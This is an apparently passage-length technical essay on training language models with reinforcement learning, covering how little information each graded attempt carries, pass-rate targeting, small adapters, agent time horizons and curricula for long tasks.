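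A good example teaches the model much more than a grade does when successes are rare. If somebody shows the model a successful attempt of a kind it would produce 1% of the time, the example gives it 6.6 bits of information, about as much as 80 graded attempts. At 0.1%, the example gives it as much as nearly 900 graded attempts. But *sft v rl* points out that somebody has to supply the example. If the model must find it by trial and error, it needs about a hundred attempts at a 1% pass rate, and the advantage disappears.

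The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord mentions this in a footnote, but it could matter a lot for long tasks. Many practical uses need reliability above 99%, and a task with hundreds of dependent steps needs each step to be even more reliable. Developers can't avoid long attempts simply by training the model on short tasks it already does well, because those grades carry little information too.

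Patel then argues that a model would spend most of its training at very low pass rates. He assumes that going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much computing as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. This assumption is the weakest part of his case, because the scaling laws he relies on describe how a model's prediction error falls as computing grows and don't establish any such rule for pass rates.

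### Why developers aim for even odds

H(p) peaks at a pass rate of 50%. GRPO learns by comparing successes with failures, and the number of success-failure pairs also peaks at 50%. In a group of eight attempts, four successes make 16 pairs, two make 12, one makes 7, and none makes zero. For a given group size, the number of pairs is proportional to p(1 − p).

Several papers reach this result in different ways. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the learning signal that is proportional to p(1 − p). *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that the estimated update is mostly noise when the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a simplified model of GRPO implies that the speed of learning is proportional to p(1 − p) raised to the power 1.5. By that formula, a model learns about half as fast from a task with a 20%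 pass rate as from one at 50%, and less than a hundredth as fast from a task at 1%. The best pass rate moves away from 50% if the grader makes more mistakes in one direction than the other, but it stays somewhere in the middle.

Some experimental evidence also supports this. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, choosing problems by their predicted pass rate. A target of 50% worked better than 30% or 70%, because the lower target brought in too many problems that the model never solved and the higher one too many that it always solved. This is one game and one small model, but the result fits the usual practice of keeping tasks with pass rates between 20% and 80%.

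### A ceiling, not a measurement

Ord notes that his numbers are upper limits on how much a model could learn from each token, and that a model may learn much less. The gap between the limits for pretraining and reinforcement learning could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in what models actually learn.

Ord checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4, which he estimates has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Storing the parameters takes about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per training token, which matches his estimate of what each token supplies. But a parameter holds much less usable information than the space it takes up. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained small models to memorize random tokens and found that they stored at most about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.4 bits per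 token of training data. This narrows Ord's gap, but 0.4 bits is still 400,000 times the per-token ceiling for a million-token attempt.

A grade can also carry more than one bit. If a grader awards one of five equally likely scores, each score gives 2.3 bits. Ord notes that a grade given as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Grading every token could in principle make the maximum information grow in proportion to the length of the attempt. Even modest partial credit seems to help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with fewer than a billion parameters to answer questions by searching, and an all-or-nothing reward gave the worst results of the three rewards compared.

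If the number of bits per attempt limits training, richer feedback should speed it up. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a stronger model grades every token of a weaker model's attempts. According to Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, the method reached 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. This fits Ord's argument, although the per-token grades also contain knowledge that the weaker model lacked. The method needs a teacher that can already do the task, so it can't train the strongest model to do tasks that no model can do yet.

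### How many bits a model needs

The biggest gap in the argument is that it covers how many bits a model receives but not how many it needs. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, says he initially accepted reasoning like Ord's but couldn't reconcile it with how quickly reinforcement learning works. Models often improve noticeably within tens of training steps. Ten steps of R1-Zero's size would produce 5,120 attempts, whose accuracy grades carry at most 640 bytes in total. Little happens in ten steps of pretraining, even though each token supplies far more information.

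In July 2026 Millidge proposed that the explanation lies in what the bits are about. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting everything, including the exact wording of a stranger's forum comment, and most of this is noise for the purpose of solving a given task. A grade carries at most one bit, but if the grader measures the right thing, that bit is about success at the task. Ord agrees in part, since he also says that much of the text on the internet is of little use.

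Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) that the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many attempts in reinforcement learning, whereas a model that learns by imitating solutions has no such filter and must treat every token as equally important. If they are right, reinforcement learning should need to store much less in the model than imitation does.

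Researchers froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and trained only a small number of added parameters. The model started at 76% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. With 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the score to 91%, while imitation raised it to 83%. With 120, reinforcement learning reached 95% and imitation 84%.

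The run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. The grades could have carried up to 90,000 bits, yet 208 bits of parameters were enough for most of the improvement, so the ceiling on information can't have limited learning here. But Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already knew how to solve the problems and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models improved much less with so few parameters. All the experiments were in mathematics.

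### Small adapters in *LoRA Without Regret*

Schulman and his colleagues had already tested the information argument on a larger scale. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters alone and adds a small "adapter" to each of its weight matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

W is the original matrix and γ is a constant. B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million.

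In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained the model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in the smallest adapter, which had rank 1. The team therefore expected that adapter to be big enough, and reinforcement learning with it matched the results of training the whole model. But in supervised learning on large collections of examples, small adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

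A second experiment used Qwen3-8B and a larger, harder set of problems, with attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. Models trained with adapters of different sizes had almost the same learning curves as models trained in full, and both learned to backtrack and check their work. The team predicts that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results.

Other papers also find that these updates are small. *Tina* used adapters to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rivals reinforcement-learning models built on the same base. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters to copy a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. One adapter with 688,000 parameters, 0.04% of the total, came within about a point of that model's score on a mathematics test.

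Thinking Machines used the information argument to make a prediction that came true, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning adds little information to a model. It isn't evidence that this amount is too little. The experiments used mathematics problems with short answers, on which the starting models already had some success.

### Training on successes alone

Millidge also cites as evidence a comparison between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Fine-tuning gives the model feedback on every token, so he argues that, judging by bits alone, it should have a huge advantage. In practice, he says, reinforcement learning does better.

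Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran a controlled version of this comparison. In each task, a model takes a range of whole numbers, applies several filters and transformations, and reports a single result. Both methods used the same questions and grader, and on two of the three question sets they also used the same number of attempts, 19,200. On each question set, Chaudhry tried nine settings for the fine-tuning and one for GRPO, but GRPO still scored 8 to 11 points higher. On questions of mixed difficulty, for example, the model started at 67.3% and reached 78.8% with GRPO and 69.6% with fine-tuning.

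Part of the gap arose because the fine-tuned model learned only from attempts made before training began. When Chaudhry drew new attempts from the improving model three times, fine-tuning recovered about 30% of the gap on one question set. The rest could come from GRPO's use of failures, its more frequent fresh attempts or other differences. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that training only on successes was competitive with GRPO. Chaudhry notes that that paper's method drew new attempts at every round and had far more problems to train on, so the two results don't contradict each other.

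This comparison doesn't count against Ord's argument. The model itself wrote the thousands of tokens in a successful attempt, so the only new information is that the grader accepted them. As *sft v rl* shows, this is at most about one bit per attempt. Fine-tuning on successes also discards the failures, so there was no reason to expect it to perform better.

In Chaudhry's experiments, GRPO made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. It raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But with 64 tries at each problem, the model already solved 98% of them before GRPO training, and the trained models solved slightly fewer.

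### When the model never produces the answer

Tan and colleagues tested the opposite situation with training data in which some questions asked for a random code. The code appeared only in the correct answer, so a model could get it right only by memorizing or guessing it. Imitation training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none in either case.

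For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model trained with GRPO made 1,536 guesses, and between 0 and 10 were right. The few correct guesses made the model slightly more likely to produce the code, but not enough to count as learning it. The model never guessed an eight-digit code correctly, so it had nothing to learn from.

The one-bit limit mattered less for answers the model often produced. On three-digit addition, where the model started at 77% accuracy, GRPO and imitation brought it to about the same level. The model stored roughly a third as much information about the individual examples after GRPO as after imitation. Tan and colleagues explain that an answer the model often writes earns the full reward repeatedly.

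Researchers still dispute how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites work in which training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, and other work in which longer training widened that range on some difficult coding tasks. A model can gain new abilities in stages if each stage makes it more likely to succeed at the next.

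If an attempt gets only one grade, at the end, Ord's ceiling on information per token is inversely proportional to the attempt's length. Whether this matters depends on how much the model still has to learn to do the task. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 attempts at day-long tasks and the model succeeds at 10% of them. The grades carry at most 4,700 bits. That would be plenty if the model needed only a small adjustment, as it seems to have done on school mathematics, but far too little if it needed to learn a new field. Nobody has measured how many bits a pretrained model would need to become competent at week-long projects.

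### Ord's conjecture about breadth

Reinforcement learning has worked well despite supplying so little information. Ord conjectures that the lack of information makes the gains narrower, so models become very good at the tasks they train on but improve less at everything else.

Ord points to the AI lab DeepMind, which used reinforcement learning to train agents to play Atari games better than people. DeepMind hoped that practice at one game would help with others, but it was usually a hindrance. Its Go program was superhuman but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. Pretraining gave models broader abilities, because for every subject that developers cared about, the text covered thousands that they hadn't thought of. People kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't known about, and Ord expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning.

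Millidge's account leads to a similar expectation for a different reason. He thinks pretraining doesn't generalize especially far either, and only seems to because the text covers so much. On his view, developers could restore breadth by training on more kinds of tasks. Ord's view implies that each new kind of task would also require many attempts, because each attempt provides little information, and that the compute needed would grow as the tasks got longer.

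Evidence on transfer from short tasks to long ones is mixed. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese coding model, on 1,700 expert-built tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On SWE-Marathon, where each software build takes several hours, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, although no training task was that long. This is encouraging, but 20 tasks is a small sample and all six benchmarks involve work close to the training tasks.

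*Gym-V* (2026) studied transfer between more varied visual tasks. Training on broad categories such as puzzles helped with other categories, while training on geometry helped least and made some results worse. Transfer was weaker in games that take many turns. For example, training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, lowered scores on the number puzzle 2048. Long tasks also take many turns, so transfer between them may also be weak, though a handful of simple games is weak evidence for this.

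To test Ord's conjecture properly, researchers would start with several copies of one pretrained model. They would give some copies more pretraining and others reinforcement learning on attempts of different lengths, until all the copies had improved equally on a chosen set of tasks. They would then compare the copies on subjects that nobody had trained for. The conjecture predicts that the reinforcement-learning copies would gain less on those subjects, and that the gap would be wider for copies trained on longer attempts. Outsiders can't easily run this test on commercial models, because they would need to know which tasks the developers had left out of training.

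## Getting first successes on long tasks

A group of attempts that all fail teaches the model nothing, so reinforcement learning can't start until the model succeeds at least occasionally. On long tasks this is difficult even for a reliable model. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ:

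| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At that pass rate, R1-Zero's training would have produced about one success every 45 training steps, or about 230 in the whole run.

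The same task would suit a model with 99.9% reliability per step, which completes it 37% of the time. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* starts from this relationship and argues that small gains in single-step accuracy can compound into very large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

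### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by assuming that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Success then declines exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

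Here t is the task's length and h is the model's 50% time horizon, which acts here as a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. High reliability requires much shorter tasks, since the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

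This fitted METR's early data reasonably well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the formula predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better at fixing their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that METR's human data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

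In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate after seeing a reanalysis of METR's data. The reanalysis used a more flexible curve, 2^(−(t/h)^k), in which the failure rate falls over the course of a task if k is below 1. The estimate of k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

The choice of curve hardly matters near the horizon but makes an enormous difference far beyond it:

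| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 10 × | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 100 × | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 59,000 | 2% |

If the failure rate were constant, tasks ten times longer than a model's horizon would be almost useless for training. On METR's curve, about one attempt in eight at these tasks would succeed. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its own agents had success rates of 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% on tasks twice as long. Starting from the 46%, a constant failure rate would predict 21% on the longer tasks, and the other two curves would predict 31% and 32%, so OpenAI's estimates fit those slower declines better.

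### What the curves can't show

Success rates can decline slowly as tasks get longer even if agents don't become more dependable as they work. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. Given equal numbers of both, it would complete 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks. Its overall failure rate would drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, but only because most of the attempts that survive the first hour are at easy tasks.

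Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations with any amount of data. Repeated runs can help, because if a model's runs at the same task nearly always end the same way, much of the variation must come from differences between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. GPT-5's results fit this pattern, since on most tasks near its horizon its runs either all succeeded or all failed.

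Contrary to Ord's revised view, Zhao's own estimates suggest that the failure rate rises during a task for the five frontier models in METR's original data. But this result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in METR's newer data it changes with how METR obtained the human times. The estimates could also mean that human working time is only a rough measure of difficulty.

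*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's, instead of modelling the task as a chain of steps. The model succeeds with probability h ÷ (h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is METR's curve with β = 1. On this view, a day-long task may be hard because of one difficult idea, in which case making the model more reliable at routine steps wouldn't help much.

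Experiments that control task length give clearer results, although they use simpler tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 attempts at tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success declined by a roughly constant factor with each added step, as it would if errors were independent. In the other eight, success dropped off at a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing.

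### Errors that models repair, and errors they pass on

The formula pⁿ assumes that every mistake is fatal, but in practice an agent can run its code, see an error message and fix the problem. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and it completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time instead of 0.004%. Learning to repair mistakes can therefore help as much as learning to make far fewer of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared samples of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while an older one tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

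Models can also do worse than the formula predicts. *R-HORIZON* (2025) tests this by linking existing mathematics problems. The model receives all the problems at once and has to answer every one correctly. If the answer to one problem is 12 and the next contains the number 30, the linked version replaces the 30 with "the previous answer plus 18", so a model that gets the first problem wrong will get the second wrong too.

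DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from AIME 2025. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 51% of the five-problem chains, but it solved 24.6%. A smaller model, R1-Qwen-7B, solved 93.6% of single MATH problems but none of the 16-problem chains, though it would have solved 35% of them if its errors had been independent. The models often stopped before answering every problem. They also tended to check only the problem they were working on, so they missed errors in earlier ones.

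The success rate could therefore be higher or lower than pⁿ, depending on whether the task lets the model notice its mistakes. A failed software test alerts the model to an error, but nothing in a list of linked arithmetic problems shows that the second answer was wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that no general theory predicts which effect will be stronger on a new task.

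### Warm starts need examples of long work

If a model never succeeds at a task, the simplest remedy is a warm start, in which the developer trains it to imitate successful attempts until it sometimes succeeds on its own, and then begins reinforcement learning. Examples help most when the model rarely succeeds, because it then learns very little from each graded attempt.

Good examples of long work are scarce. Many people have described how they check a calculation, but far fewer have written a running account of a month's work. A scientific article describes the experiment that worked, and a software repository contains the code that remains. Neither includes much about the week somebody spent on a bad idea, how they realized it was bad, or what they decided to keep. Discussion threads and the edit histories of software projects preserve some of this, but they usually leave out the reasoning.

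A developer could pay people to record their work, but a month-long example would cost at least a month's wages. It is cheaper to train on attempts by a stronger model. *KLong* (2026), which trains an open model for very long tasks, collected thousands of long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at tasks based on research papers. Many were too long for the open model to process at once, so *KLong* cut each attempt into overlapping pieces and kept the beginning, which contains the task, in every piece. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, raising the time limit in stages.

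The strongest model has no better model to copy, though, and the examples can be much shorter than the work developers care about. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a warm start on agent attempts averaging 45,000 tokens. Lambert's estimate for the harder problems ahead started at 1 million tokens.

### Curricula keep the pass rate moderate

A curriculum avoids the need for complete examples by starting with shorter tasks. If a model completes each step with 99% reliability, the developer can start with tasks of 69 independent steps, which the model passes about 50% of the time. Once training has halved the error rate, the model passes tasks of about 138 steps at the same rate, and after ten halvings it can train on tasks of about 70,000 steps. The developer never has to train the model on tasks that it solves only once in 23,000 attempts.

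This is the best answer to the claim that successes become too rare on long tasks. It works only if suitable tasks exist at every length in between and practice at one length raises the success rate at the next.

Developers can also lengthen the attempts while keeping the tasks the same. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained an agent to do online research and began with a limit of 25 turns, where a turn is one round of using tools. In a comparison run that allowed 75 turns from the start, results were no better at first and then got worse. An unskilled agent that has taken a wrong approach uses the extra turns to continue with it, so the longer attempts use more computation without succeeding more often.

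*Elastic Horizon* (2026) automatically adjusts the limit on an agent's turns based on how long successful attempts have been. For a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on everyday tasks in simulated apps, raising a fixed limit from 10 to 30 turns increased the score from about 17% to about 60%, but much higher limits helped little more. The automatic limit rose when it started at 10 turns and fell when it started at 50.

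### Chaining short problems into long ones

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of a growing curriculum. The paper chains word problems from GSM8K into longer ones. In one example, the first problem is to work out how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The answer, $10, sets the price of a wallet in a problem about Betty's savings, and the answer to that problem sets the length of the letters in the next one, about James. The model has to solve every problem and carry each result forward to get the final number.

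The team trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. It began with single problems, then moved to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 training steps and 200 examples at each length. The grader looked only at the last answer. For comparison, the team spent the same amount of computing on single problems only, on a random mixture of all five lengths, and on five-problem chains only. These are the percentages of test chains that each version solved:

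| Problems in chain | Before training | Single problems only | Random mixture | Five-problem chains only | Growing curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 12.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 2.0 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Only the curriculum helped with long chains. Training on five-problem chains alone failed because the model started with a pass rate below 4%, which gave it few successes to learn from. Each stage of the curriculum also prepared the model for the next one. After training on chains of up to three problems, and before training on any four-problem chains, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7%.

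Motwani and colleagues explain the advantage of a curriculum with a simplified model. When a fraction s of attempts succeed, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to s times the number of attempts. If s shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer, the number of attempts has to grow exponentially to maintain that ratio. In a curriculum, the model has already mastered the earlier steps, so it usually reaches the new one, and the number of attempts per update only has to grow in proportion to the task's length.

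The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier lessons, that each added step requires its own separable skill, and that the developer can stop and grade the task at any length. Chained arithmetic comes close to meeting the last condition, but few real projects do. In the abstract of its 2026 conference version, *h1* is more cautious than in the first version and claims only that curricula "could achieve" an exponential improvement.

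The training also improved results on some other tests. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single GSM8K problems. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while results on geometry got slightly worse. Because AIME has only 30 questions, the doubled score amounts to fewer than two more correct answers per attempt.

*R-HORIZON* also trained on its linked problems, using R1-Qwen-7B, a stronger model that already wrote long reasoning traces. Training on single problems raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 48.3% to 57.9%, while training on linked pairs raised it to 65.4%. On linked pairs of AIME problems, training on single problems raised the score only from 16.4% to 16.7%, while training on pairs raised it to 34.1%.

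The 7.5-point gain is the best of the single-problem results. Training on pairs beat training on single problems by an average of 1.8 points across four mathematics tests, and training on chains of four did slightly worse than training on single problems. The gains on longer chains were much more consistent. On chains of eight MATH problems, the model solved 8.4% after training on single problems, 21.4% after training on pairs and 50.6% after training on chains of four.

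### How training cost grows with depth

Even if a curriculum works, it might require too much training as tasks get longer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with computer-generated logic puzzles in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (earlier titled *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?*). Each puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "Alice has fur" and "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and asks which of four conclusions follows. The depth D is the number of layers in the proof. The software makes the other three conclusions impossible to prove by removing or reversing one starting fact or rule in each of their proofs.

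The team trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each depth and counted the training steps, T, that it took to reach 90% accuracy. The results closely followed a power law:

T ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ depended on how rich the logic was. With only simple if-then rules it was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of steps. With "and", "or", "not" and rules that apply to everyone, it was 2.60, so doubling the depth multiplied the number of steps by about six. A power law fitted better than an exponential in every case. This is encouraging because exponential growth would soon make deeper puzzles infeasible.

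Curricula helped here too. For rules that use "and", γ was 1.33 with a curriculum, 1.70 with a random mixture of depths and 2.36 with only the deepest puzzles. Ten times the depth would take about 21, 50 and 230 times as many steps. These figures leave out the extra compute for the longer attempts that deeper puzzles presumably need.

The exponent of the power law determines whether training on long tasks is practical. If depth grew in proportion to working time, an exponent of 1.05 would mean that training on week-long (40-hour) tasks takes about 48 times as many steps as training on hour-long ones. An exponent of 2.60 would mean about 15,000 times as many. Nobody knows which exponent would apply to software or research, or whether the law would hold at all.

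The puzzles also don't test how a model gets its first success, because each has four options and random guessing is right 25% of the time at any depth. This may explain why training on only the deepest puzzles eventually worked for Wang and colleagues but failed in *h1*, where a lucky guess at the final number is very unlikely. Real projects are more like *h1*, because guessing won't complete a month of engineering work.

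Training may also be unable to improve some skills past a certain point. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) studied models that had to reason without writing anything down. With a curriculum, a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 98% accuracy on problems that required it to look up to 256 steps ahead. But the gains levelled off with more training, which suggests that each model has a limit. This limit may not apply to ordinary reasoning models, because they can write down intermediate results.

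### Changing only the number of actions

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so it is hard to know whether length itself is the problem. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks whose versions have the same rules and need the same kind of reasoning but take different numbers of actions. In Sudoku, for example, the number of empty cells sets the length. They also used Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle, and a simulated online shop. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's *horizon length*.

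Increasing task length alone destabilized training. On longer versions, performance could improve for a while and then collapse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to find successful attempts and to work out which actions caused a result.

The team then made the same tasks effectively shorter. One method lets the model combine several actions in one turn, such as filling three cells, and another divides the goal into subgoals. Both made training more stable and improved the final results. A model that gets each decision right 99% of the time will get 45 separate decisions all right 64% of the time, but 15 combined ones 86% of the time, provided the combined decisions are no harder. A task's effective length may therefore depend largely on how a developer sets it up. For example, an agent that can run a whole test suite with one command has fewer chances to go wrong than one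 that must click through menus.

Agents trained on the shortened tasks could often solve longer ones without more training. *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's summary of the study, gives the example of a model that trained on Sudoku grids with 20 to 30 empty cells and could solve some with 45. The summary also reports that the skill didn't carry over to puzzles that required an unfamiliar solving technique.

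### Whether short-task skill adds up

The evidence so far suggests that practice on short tasks prepares a model for somewhat longer tasks but not much longer ones. In the logic experiments, training at greater depths let a model solve deeper problems, but its accuracy fell to chance at about three times its training depth. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found a steeper decline. A small model that had learned by imitation to complete every four-step task completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks.

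Compounding errors explain part of this decline, but the model also became less accurate at single steps on longer tasks. When researchers gave it a correct record of the task so far and asked for the next action, it was right 100% of the time on four-step tasks, 69% on eight-step tasks and 50% on 16-step tasks. Longer tasks left it with more material to keep track of, even when all of it was correct.

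Motwani and colleagues similarly suggest that long chains need separate skills that single problems never exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Before training, their model solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of pairs. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of pairs. Extra practice on single problems improved the model's results on those but barely changed its results on long chains.

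Sudoku gave a more favourable result because a grid with more empty cells needs more of the same moves, and the current grid shows the model everything it has done. Skill learned on short tasks should carry over best to longer ones when, as in Sudoku, the agent can always see the current state of its work. Good notes or well-organized files might give an agent the same advantage on a software project, but the agent would have to keep them up to date itself.

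### New abilities or existing ones

To take a model from hour-long tasks to month-long ones, a curriculum has to add new abilities, not only refine the ones the model already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that current methods can do this. They gave models many tries at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and compared their pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries.

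The trained models did better with one try, but as the number of tries grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

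Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. In their experiments, training a model to imitate a stronger one widened that range. They studied the methods of early 2025, mostly on short problems, and suggest that more training or multi-turn tasks might change the result.

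*h1* provides some evidence that training with a curriculum might widen the range of problems a model can solve. Motwani and colleagues gave their models up to 128 tries at chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems gave no advantage over the original model that lasted as the number of tries grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The model trained with a curriculum was still well ahead at 128 tries. Other work has found that longer training can widen the range of coding tasks a model can solve.

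The two results are compatible. The original model in *h1* could already solve each small problem, and it gained the ability to carry results through a long sequence. Whether that counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends partly on definitions.

For long tasks, the distinction matters less than it seems. A model with 99% reliability per step can in principle complete a 1,000-step task, but it has only about a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries. If training raises its reliability to 99.9%, it succeeds 37% of the time on a single try. Yue and colleagues would describe this as making existing solutions more likely, but the trained model could do a job that the original almost never finished.

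Their objection is stronger when a long task depends on an idea that the model never produces. Greater reliability doesn't help then, and a curriculum helps only if some shorter task makes the idea likely enough to appear. Developers can build such a curriculum for arithmetic because they know in advance which skills the final task requires, but they usually don't know this for an unsolved research problem.

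### What chained arithmetic leaves out

The problems in *h1* and *R-HORIZON* come as a numbered list. Each has one correct answer, every one matters, and solving them in order is always the right approach, so the model doesn't have to decide what to work on. These chains of problems are good for studying how errors compound, but a model can't learn from them to choose a goal, notice that a goal has become pointless or ask for missing information. METR's staff found in 2025 that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for relevant information.

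Chains of short tasks also never reward a model for abandoning an approach. On a real project, a person may spend three days on an approach, realize that it won't work and start again with what they've learned. A model needs some way to learn when starting again is worthwhile, but a short task seldom lasts long enough for the model to face that choice.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) shows that training on longer examples can teach an agent to keep going when it should stop. It compares agents trained on examples of computer work of different lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. The 4K agent gave up too easily, and the 16K agent was the best at recovering from setbacks. But on one text-editing task, the 16K agent succeeded in only three of eight attempts and took 23 rounds on average, while the 8K agent succeeded in five and took 13.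 On another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw and broke the program while trying to fix it.

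## Working out which steps earned the result

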